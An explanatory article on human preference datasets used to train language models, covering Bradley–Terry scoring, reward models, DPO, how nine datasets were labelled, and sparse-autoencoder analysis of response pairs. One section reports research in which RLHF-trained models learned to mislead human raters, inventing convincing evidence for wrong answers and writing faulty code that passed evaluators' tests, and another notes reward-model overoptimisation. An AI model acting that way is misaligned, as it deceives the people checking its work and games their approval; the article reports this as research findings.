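# What human preference datasets measure in language-model training, and how to interpret them

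## What is a preference dataset, and how is it used in training?

A preference dataset is a collection of entries that each contain a request, two or more candidate answers, and a record of which answer somebody preferred. Companies and university groups compile these datasets to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can write fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers, and after that on preferences.

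Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to define a good one. When Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected one of the most widely used preference datasets for the Anthropic paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which converts the comparisons into a numerical score and trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

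### One preference pair and its three sources

A preference dataset usually consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label marking the preferred one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" One response uses emojis and says it depends on individual beliefs. The other says yes, because meat in a split roll is a sandwich. An annotator, who may be a paid rater or an ordinary user, chooses between them. If the annotator picks the second answer, it becomes the chosen response and the emoji answer the rejected response.

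The pair doesn't record why the annotator chose one response over the other. The annotator may have wanted a definite answer, disliked emojis, or clicked in a hurry, and a model trained on the pair learns from every difference between the two texts at once. Some datasets also include annotators' reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset collected at Meta in which annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

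Movva and colleagues describe the making of a dataset as three steps. Someone supplies a prompt p. Something, usually a language model, generates the responses rA and rB. Someone or something then supplies the label y, which equals 1 if rA wins and 0 if rB does. The probability of a particular entry is the product of three terms, where the vertical bar means "given":

Pr(p, rA, rB, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(rA, rB | p) · Pr(y | rA, rB, p)

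Only the last term contains anybody's preferences. The other two determine what those preferences can be about.

Preference datasets differ in where their prompts come from. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers type their own requests for help and, in separate sessions, "red-team" the model, which means trying to provoke harmful answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to the participant, and two on something controversial in the participant's community. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a safety dataset from Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had language models write 77.6% of the prompts, with instructions to violate written safety guidelines. Choices made on such prompts reveal little about what people prefer in answers to everyday requests,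 such as travel advice.

The sources of the responses vary just as much. HH-RLHF draws mainly on Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), in three batches. The first batch came from an early model. For the second, a scoring model trained on the first batch picked the best of several samples. The third came from models already trained with RLHF, which the researchers updated roughly weekly. Earlier choices therefore influenced which responses people compared later. In PRISM, up to four different models answer the opening prompt, and the highest-rated one then supplies both responses on every later turn. In any of these datasets, a label can show a preference only about ways in which the responses differ.

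A label's meaning depends on the question the annotator answered. HH-RLHF's helpfulness workers chose the more helpful and honest response, while its red-teamers chose the more *harmful* one, so training a harmless model requires reversing the red-teamers' choices. Community Alignment's annotators were told to rely solely on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. Each pair usually has only one label, even where people would disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that major public datasets either use a single annotator or merge several judgements into one.

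### From choices to scores

Training needs a way to get from a heap of yes-or-no choices to a quantity that a computer can increase. Nearly all work in the field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

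Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ. If response A scores 2.5 and response B scores 1.5, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds that A wins by e, about 2.7. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a score on its own has no meaning. Chess Elo ratings use the same idea, and Bai and colleagues convert one point of score difference into about 174 Elo points.

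The model relies on a strong assumption about people, that their preferences place all responses to a prompt on a single scale. Under the model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this pattern if a population is split between two tastes, or if one person attends to different qualities in different pairings.

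### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns the score r. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to minimise is

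loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one. How strongly a pair changes the score difference is equal to the probability the reward model gives to the opposite outcome. A pair that the model already predicts with 95% confidence therefore has little effect. If someone reverses the label on that pair, its effect is nineteen times as large and in the wrong direction. A modest number of wrong labels can therefore have a large effect if they are concentrated in one kind of request.

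Bai and colleagues tested whether such scores behave like probabilities. They grouped held-out comparisons by score difference and counted how often their reward model, which they call a preference model, ranked the pair correctly. With helpfulness data alone, the model's accuracy closely followed the logistic curve. With helpfulness and harmlessness data mixed, the model was slightly under-confident. Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and here it holds only for comparisons like those in the training data.

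In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human reads these answers. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because unrestricted training will find text that scores well for bad reasons. Training then maximises the average of r(p, answer) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the starting one. This divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

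Bai and colleagues tested how far a reward model's scores can be trusted when a language model is trained to raise them. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on the first reward model and used the second to check the results. Both sets of scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model's scores rose more than the second's, a sign that the language model's outputs were starting to score well because of quirks in the first reward model.

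A developer can fit more than one score. Ji and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and fitted a second network, a "cost model", to the harm judgements. An added term in its loss pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below, so that zero marks a safety boundary. One of their models, trained with both scores, beat the version without this training on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons. When the score came from a single combined judgement, the figure was 88.6%. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the separate labels may not explain the whole difference.

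### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the penalised objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form: the ideal model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Reading that equation backwards gives the score in terms of the model:

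r(p, answer) = β · log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt the last term cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

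Each log-ratio is a response's new log-probability minus its starting log-probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected one's by 5. The log-ratios then differ by 10, and multiplying by β gives 1, which corresponds to an implicit 73% chance that the chosen response wins.

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, and many open models use it. Its result also depends closely on the pairs in the dataset. Reinforcement learning scores new answers that the model generates during training, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often generated by other models. DPO also has no separate scoring model for the developer to examine before training, so it is more important to examine the data.

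### Measuring how well a score predicts choices

Researchers who try to explain a preference dataset often use the AUC, or "area under the curve", to measure how well their explanation predicts annotators' choices. The AUC is the probability that a predictor gives response A a higher chance of being preferred in a random pair where the annotator chose A than in a random pair where the annotator chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For example, if a predictor gives A chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 in three pairs where A was chosen, and 0.6 and 0.2 in two pairs where B was chosen, it orders five of the six possible comparisons correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every prediction would leave it unchanged.

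A reward model is unlikely to reach an AUC near 1 on preference data. Movva and colleagues fitted reward models to several datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, and reached AUCs from 0.716 on votes from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena to 0.833 on Reddit comments. On Community Alignment, increasing the model's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the share of choices it predicted correctly only from 68.6% to 68.7%, which suggests that accuracy is limited mostly by the choices themselves. The Reddit figure may be high partly because the researchers kept only pairs of comments with a lopsided vote.

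### Nine datasets and their labels

The datasets in the table are all used for the same kind of training, but not all of them record human choices. The last three come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the laboratory's method for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. OLMo 2 is a family of open models, and Dolci is the data for its successor, Olmo 3.

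| Dataset | Size | Source of responses | Instructions | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | Anthropic models, mostly 52 billion parameters | Choose the more helpful and honest reply; when red-teaming, the more harmful | Paid crowdworkers |
| PRISM | 27,172 rated sets of replies | 21 models | Rate each reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect"; no guidelines on what is good | 1,500 paid participants |
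| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Rely solely on your own opinion | 3,603 paid annotators |
| LMArena | Two large releases, about 100,000 and 140,000 entries | Competing chatbots | Vote for the better reply; no rubric | Users' votes |
| Stanford Human Preferences 2 | About 4.8 million pairs | People commenting on Reddit and similar forums | None | Forum votes |
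| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 pairs | Small Llama models fine-tuned on example answers | Follow written guidelines on helpfulness and harm | People and AI jointly |
| Tulu 3 mixture | About 270,000 pairs | A pool of models, including Tulu's own | Rate helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following | AI judge (GPT-4o) |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 378,000 pairs | 20 models | As for Tulu 3 | AI judge |
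| Dolci | Varies by release | Mainly one large and one much smaller model | Mainly none | Mainly a rule: the larger model's answer wins |

Even when people supplied the labels, the annotators differed greatly between datasets. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators for HH-RLHF, 28 of whom made most of the choices. About 80% of the data came from US-based workers whom Anthropic recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, though all of them spoke English and the sample leans white, Western and educated. They rated replies on a slider instead of choosing between them, so anyone who wants pairs has to construct them. Movva and colleagues paired the top-rated reply with the bottom-rated one. Community Alignment hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

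Votes are a less controlled kind of evidence. LMArena's users have the advantage of judging answers to their own questions, but they are self-selected and untrained. Reddit readers vote on comments one at a time and may not compare them at all. The dataset's builders later pair two comments and label the one with more votes as preferred. A comment's total also depends on how many people scrolled far enough to see it. To reduce such noise, Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser.

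PKU-SafeRLHF combines the work of 28 full-time human annotators with AI annotation. Ji and colleagues credit this combination with making the labels more consistent than those in their earlier dataset, BeaverTails. But using a single model across the whole dataset would make the labels more consistent whether or not its output matched what people prefer, so consistency alone doesn't show how closely the labels reflect human judgment.

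In some preference datasets, an AI model supplies some or all of the labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness. UltraFeedback, a widely used later dataset, took its labels from GPT-4. The Tulu 3 recipe has GPT-4o rate several responses to each prompt, then pairs a higher-rated one with a lower-rated one. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a harmful behaviour of OLMo 2 back to its preference data. It reports that 20 language models wrote the responses but does not name the labeller. OLMo 2 followed the Tulu 3 recipe, including the AI judge. A pattern in these labels is evidence about GPT-4o and the rubric it received. It may also match what people like, but that has to be checked.

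For most of Dolci, the developers mark a large model's answer as chosen over a very small model's without any comparison of the two, because they assume that the larger model generally writes better answers. Such a label reflects a difference between two models and the developers' belief that the difference is an improvement.

Readers can't always tell from a dataset's name which labels an experiment used. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and responses for one set of training runs, but discarded the participants' ratings and had a GPT-4o judge choose the winners according to a specified value, such as tradition. Filtering a dataset can also change whose preferences it represents. Movva and colleagues removed non-English prompts from every dataset they studied, which leaves at most about a third of Community Alignment's comparisons, so their findings on that dataset describe its English-language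 annotators.

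## Which preferences can a dataset measure at all?

A label can show a preference only where the two responses differ, so Movva and colleagues call these differences a dataset's measurable preferences. Its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response annotators chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can examine them before paying for any labels.

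### A toy dataset with no contrast

Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would prefer a secular one about healing taking time. To see what labels can reveal here, suppose that a response's score is the sum of two parts:

r = a · F + b · S

F is 1 if the response affirms faith and 0 if it is secular. S is 1 if the response lists practical steps and 0 if it doesn't. The weights a and b, which training has to estimate, represent how much annotators like each property.

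Now suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs in which both responses are secular and only one lists practical steps. Annotators choose the response with steps 730 times. The score difference in every pair is b, and under the Bradley–Terry model a 73% win rate means that b is about 1. The weight a drops out because F is 0 for both responses, so a = 5 fits the labels as well as a = −5. A million more labels on such pairs would make the estimate of b more precise but provide no information about a, even if every annotator were devout.

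Adding religious responses may not solve the problem. If half the prompts have two secular responses and the other half have two religious ones, F still cancels within every pair. The dataset contains both kinds of answer, but no annotator ever chooses between them.

In most real cases, a dataset can measure a preference to some degree. If 1% of the pairs in a 10,000-pair dataset contrast a religious answer with a secular one, only 100 labels bear on that preference, and the estimated win rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Annotators also may not care about the difference between the two answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some annotators have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it.

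Asking people directly what they want depends less on the responses, but it can miss some preferences too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which studies the PRISM sample, warns that people probably don't mention qualities they take for granted because chatbots usually have them.

### Two properties that always occur together

A dataset can also leave a preference undetermined even when the responses in each pair differ clearly. Suppose that in every pair, one response affirms faith and gives no practical steps, while the other is secular and gives them. Annotators choose the religious response 27% of the time. The score difference is now a − b, so the labels show only that a − b is about −1. Many combinations of weights produce this difference, including the three below.

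| Possible explanation | a | b | Religious without steps beats secular with steps | Religious with steps beats secular with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators dislike religious answers | −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Annotators only want practical steps | 0 | 1 | 27% | 50% |
| Annotators like religious answers, and like steps even more | 2 | 3 | 27% | 88% |

All three explanations fit the labels equally well, but they differ on whether annotators like religious answers. A reward model trained on this dataset must score a religious answer with practical steps, but the labels don't determine what that score should be. More labels on the same kind of pair wouldn't help, whereas a few hundred on pairs like those in the last column would distinguish between the explanations.

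Movva and colleagues found that 27% of the pairs in Community Alignment differ in whether a response "offers cultural/spiritual reflections rather than concrete practical details". After adjusting for length, they found that such a response is 25 percentage points less likely to win. We can't tell from this figure alone whether annotators dislike spiritual content or want the missing practical details.

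### PRISM and Community Alignment compared

The source of the responses can matter more than the instructions to annotators. According to Movva and colleagues, PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start "values-guided" conversations. The researchers examined how the responses in each dataset differ using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that condenses those differences into a short list of describable features.

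The features that distinguish paired responses in PRISM mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with the question. In 20% of pairs, only one response declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic. Only one mentions being an AI in 15% of pairs, and only one asks a follow-up question in 27%. When the topic is abortion, often only one response gives a substantive answer. PRISM can therefore show whether people like a chatbot that avoids such questions, but it is less suited to showing which of two substantive answers they prefer.

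Community Alignment's features are more often about content. Its responses differ in whether they recommend traditional and cautious choices (20% of pairs), stress community and social ties (17%), suggest places off the beaten path (13%) or focus on luxury (10%). Style varies less than in PRISM, though 16% of pairs still contrast prose with lists.

Movva and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how each dataset obtained its responses. PRISM drew them independently from 21 models at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to write several answers reflecting diverse values. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models also differed and Community Alignment supplied some of the opening prompts itself. The autoencoder was also limited to 32 features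 per dataset, so a contrast missing from the list may still occur in some pairs.

### How much variation ordinary sampling misses

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the responses more directly. To learn how much people's preferences vary, they first commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers selected three responses to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

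The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to "secular-rational" ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Each choice is scored 0 for one end of a dimension, 0.5 for the balanced answer or 1 for the other end, and a person's score on that dimension is the average of their choices. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

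Language models varied much less. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. GPT-4o scored the models' answers. When tested on the survey responses, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time.

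This uniformity limits what annotators can choose between. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each model, drawing each answer independently, as is standard. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

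The researchers then asked a model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt named neither. They call this negatively correlated sampling because each kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. If every ordinary answer had the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage in sets of four would imply a chance of about 4% per answer. Reaching 60% with ordinary answers would then take roughly twenty-two per prompt, and probably more in practice, since some prompts rarely produce a traditional answer.

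To test whether coverage affects training, the team built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first used ordinary samples from a single Llama model, the second PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third Llama's answers to the diversity prompt. In all three, the GPT-4o judge picked the winners according to a target value, so any difference in the results had to come from the responses.

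The researchers tuned two sizes of Llama on each dataset, using DPO, reinforcement learning and plain imitation of the chosen answers. They then had the same judge compare each tuned model with its original version. Models tuned on ordinarily sampled answers expressed the target value more strongly than the originals in little more than half of comparisons, close to chance. Models tuned on answers from the diversity prompt did so in around 70–90%. Answers from one model prompted for diversity were thus more useful for training than answers sampled independently from 21 models. Because an AI judge both supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment shows how much models can learn from consistent labels. Human labels are noisier, so the gains from them could be smaller.

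Prompting for diversity can also create the kind of entangled pair described earlier. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Annotators may have rejected them for being off-topic. One response urged a user who wanted stylish outfits for a formal event to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake, and another told a beginner who wanted help building a website to consider the environmental impact of their online presence. The instruction to represent diverse values probably produced many of these digressions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it.

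### What annotators cannot see

Even a clear contrast between two responses is of limited use if the annotator can't judge the difference that matters. Suppose someone asks how long to rest a sprained ankle. If both responses recommend two weeks, the pair has no contrast on that point. If one recommends two days and the other two weeks, an annotator without medical knowledge can judge only which answer sounds right. A doctor might recognise the better advice, but still wouldn't find out whether the user followed it and recovered. More labels of the same kind won't solve any of these problems. A missing contrast can be fixed only with different responses, while annotators who can't tell which answer is right need more knowledge or more time to check. Measuring later consequences requires a record of what happens after the user reads the answer.

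*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on what happens when raters lack access to the truth. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, two tasks where they could check correctness independently. People then had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and ten to judge each program. In all three versions of the experiment, training raised approval but barely improved correctness.

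| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on LMArena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human checking | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

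After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and defended them with more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often.

The size of these effects is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the language model received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages that averaged about 5,000, so it usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Chandna's team repeated the version based on LMArena votes with a newer language model that could reason before answering, and gave both models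 the full text. Correctness then rose with the reward. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming models. The original researchers replied that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long text. On either view, the reading experiments show what can happen when answers are rewarded without being checked against the passage, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary preference training misleads people.

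*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) measured an outcome that occurs after the reader has seen the text. Participants decided whether short social-media posts came from a person or an AI. A model gave them hints about what to look for, such as informal phrasing or neatly balanced sentences, but no verdict. The researchers collected 18,891 preferences between pairs of hints from 1,819 people, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model and trained a language model to write hints that scored well.

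The training did produce hints that people liked. In a separate test, participants preferred them to hints from untuned commercial models 62.2% of the time. Their effect on decisions was much smaller. The researchers randomly assigned 1,277 people to different kinds of hint and estimated how often each group classified posts correctly:

| Hints shown | All posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|
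| None | 50.2% | 45.4% |
| From the untuned model | 51.2% | 42.4% |
| Tuned on people's preferences | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Tuned on people's decisions | 63.8% | 60.8% |

The preference-tuned hints did not help with AI-written posts. They appeared to help with human-written posts, partly because they tended to suggest a human author, whoever wrote the post. Only 97 people saw these hints, so their overall gain of four points over no hints is uncertain. It is much clearer that they helped less than the decision-tuned hints.

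Shu and colleagues looked at pairs of hints about AI-written posts, where one hint pointed towards AI authorship and the other towards a human author. Participants chose the hint that pointed the right way only 50.8% of the time, which is unsurprising given that people without hints could barely tell AI-written and human-written posts apart. Length had a larger effect. When one hint was more than 50 words longer than the other, participants chose the longer one 58.7% of the time.

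The best-performing hints came from a model trained on 21,263 decisions that people had made after reading hints, and on the true author of each post. Preference tuning used neither. Another version of the model, rewarded for classifying posts correctly on its own, reached 85.6% accuracy, but people who read its hints reached only 54.7%. To write hints that improved people's decisions, the model also needed evidence of how readers responded to them, which a record of preferred hints doesn't contain.

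## How does a sparse autoencoder turn response pairs into readable features?

A reward model can predict which of two responses an annotator will choose, but it returns only a score, which doesn't show what in the text led to it. Researchers have often dealt with this by picking a property in advance, such as length or flattery, and checking whether annotators prefer responses with more of it. That approach finds only properties somebody thought to look for. Movva and colleagues wanted to discover the properties from the data. They use a sparse autoencoder to condense the differences between paired responses into 32 numbers, then have a language model describe in words what each number represents. They use the annotators' choices only in the last step, when they estimate how each number relates to those choices.

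This example pair is modelled on an entry in Community Alignment. The prompt asks for a scenic bike tour of the Californian coast. Response A lists the stops in bullets, with a distance for each day, in 90 words. Response B describes a similar route in two paragraphs totalling 120 words and mentions a little-known cove. The annotator chooses A, so y = 1. The features named below come from Community Alignment, but their activations for this pair are invented.

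### Subtracting the embeddings

The method starts from text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI embedding model that returns 1,536 numbers for each response. They then subtract one list from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two responses, and e_Δ is the difference between them. Both bike-tour answers are about cycling in California, so subtracting cancels much of what their embeddings share. The remainder reflects the bullets, the daily distances and the cove. A simple predictor given only the difference also predicted choices better than one given both embeddings side by side.

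Nobody can read e_Δ directly. Bullet points affect many of its 1,536 entries, and each entry responds to many properties of a text.

The method leaves out the prompt, which makes little difference to its predictions on average. With embeddings of the responses alone, the average AUC for predicting choices was 0.717. Adding the prompt raised it to 0.722, and adding terms for how prompt and response interact raised it to 0.726. The researchers suggest that responses often restate the important parts of a request, as when an answer begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". On HH-RLHF, however, the interaction terms raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, probably because this dataset mixes ordinary requests with attempts to provoke harm. Whether a refusal is a good reply depends on which kind of request it answers, and its wording may not show that.

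### Compressing the difference into a few features

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs the input from the compressed version. In a sparse autoencoder, most of the numbers in the compressed version must be zero. Two formulas describe it:

z = S(W_enc · e_Δ + b_enc)

ê_Δ = W_dec · z + b_dec

In the first formula, W_enc is a table of 32 × 1,536 weights that turns the embedding difference into 32 numbers, and b_enc is a list of 32 constants. S keeps a few of the results and sets the rest to zero. The nonzero values in z are the features' activations. In the second formula, W_dec holds a list of 1,536 numbers for each feature, which is the feature's direction in the embedding space. The network multiplies each direction by its activation, then adds the results and a list of constants, b_dec, to get ê_Δ, its reconstruction of the original difference. Training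 adjusts all the weights and constants, about 100,000 in total, to minimize the squared error ‖e_Δ − ê_Δ‖².

For the bike-tour pair, z might look like this:

| Feature | Activation |
|---|---|
| Uses narrative prose, not lists | −1.6 |
| Emphasises actionable steps over abstract mindset advice | +0.7 |
| Recommends off-the-beaten-path options | −0.6 |
| Centres on time management | +0.5 |
| The other 28 features | 0 |

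A positive activation means response A has more of the property, and a negative one means response B does. Prose gets −1.6 because the paragraphs are in response B.

Limiting how many features can be active at once makes them readable. If all 32 could be active, the network could spread the contrast between lists and prose across many of them and reconstruct the embedding difference just as well. With only about four active per pair, it reconstructs the embedding difference more accurately if each feature matches a contrast that recurs as a unit across many pairs.

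Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the rule that S follows. An earlier rule kept a fixed number of activations, K, for every input. BatchTopK instead takes a batch of B inputs and keeps the B × K largest activations in the whole batch. Suppose a batch has two pairs and K is 2. The first pair has activations of 5, −4, 3 and 0.5, and the second has 2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. BatchTopK keeps 5, −4, 3 and 2, so the first pair gets three features and the second gets one. The older rule would have dropped the 3 and kept the 0.4. Responses that differ in many ways can therefore have more active features than responses that are nearly identical. (With negative activations allowed, "largest" has to mean furthest from zero.)

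After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. Bussmann and colleagues set it by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, explains that a threshold ensures an input's features don't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

Movva and colleagues changed the usual design in two ways. First, they allowed negative activations, which most sparse autoencoders do not. Without negative values, a zero on the feature "A uses more prose" could mean either that neither answer uses more prose or that B does, and in practice such networks learned two features for one contrast, one for each direction. With negative values, a single feature covers both directions. Second, they used very few features. Autoencoders for the internal activity of language models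 need thousands (those of Bussmann and colleagues had between 3,072 and 24,576), but paired responses to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways.

The training also uses a Matryoshka loss, named after Russian nesting dolls. The network reconstructs the embedding difference twice, once with all 32 features and once with only the first eight, and training minimises the sum of the two errors. The first eight features therefore tend to capture broad differences, while the remaining 24 can capture finer ones.

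### Putting a feature into words

At this point a feature is a list of weights with no description. To get one, Movva and colleagues sample five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's activations and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes response A from response B in all of them. For the first feature in the table, response A would be in prose and response B would contain a list in each of the five pairs. They instruct GPT-5 to give a short, concrete property and avoid vague ones such as "is helpful". GPT-5 makes five attempts, each with a different sample of pairs.

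A description that fits five extreme examples may not fit the rest, so the researchers test each one on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, reads the description and both responses, and answers +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the activations:

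fidelity = corr(z_j, a_j)

where z_j is the activation of feature j in each pair and a_j is the model's answer for that pair. On the bike-tour pair, "uses narrative prose, not lists" fits B, so the answer is −1, which agrees with the activation of −1.6. The researchers keep the best of the five descriptions and discard the feature if even that one's correlation isn't statistically significant. This is a variant of a standard procedure. In the usual version, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, the model predicts which words of a text activate the feature.

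The test is fairly lenient. After correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 on 300 pairs is enough to pass, and the correction doesn't account for choosing the best of five descriptions. The number of features that passed ranged from 16 on PKU-SafeRLHF to 31 on Community Alignment. Average fidelity across the seven datasets was 0.33. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because activations vary in size while the answers take only three values, but many descriptions must still fit their features only loosely. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading pairs with a range of activations before drawing conclusions.

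The researchers chose to use 32 features in total. When they raised the total to 128, the share of features that were both well described and distinct from one another fell from 39.3% to 29.2%, and predictions of annotators' choices didn't improve. But the longer list contained more distinct features overall (72 rather than 24 on Community Alignment). The researchers also chose the average number of active features per pair, which was four, and they note that datasets with very long responses may need more.

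### From features to win-rate changes

The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_j · z_j + γ · ℓ_Δ)

The left-hand side is the chance that the annotator chooses A, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The activation is z_j, and ℓ_Δ is A's word count minus B's, which is −30 for the bike tour. The regression estimates the constant α and the weights β_j and γ. This is close to a Bradley–Terry model in which the score difference is a sum of readable parts. Length has its own term because annotators in many datasets favour longer answers, and features that mostly track length would appear to be separate preferences without it.

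The researchers rescale the activations so that an increase of one standard deviation in feature j's activation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β_j. A weight of −0.37, roughly the average effect of prose across Community Alignment's annotators, multiplies the odds by 0.69.

Odds are hard to picture, so the researchers also report a win-rate change. They replace the activation with D_j, which is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative, and drop the pairs in which it is zero. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, spell out the calculation, which they reuse to study the choices of AI judges:

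Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_j · D_j + γ · ℓ_Δ)

win-rate change = average of [σ(α + β_j + γ · ℓ_Δ) − σ(α + γ · ℓ_Δ)]

The first term in the brackets is A's predicted chance of winning if A has the property, and the second is A's predicted chance if B has it instead. The difference in length is the same in both terms. The average covers all pairs in which the feature is active.

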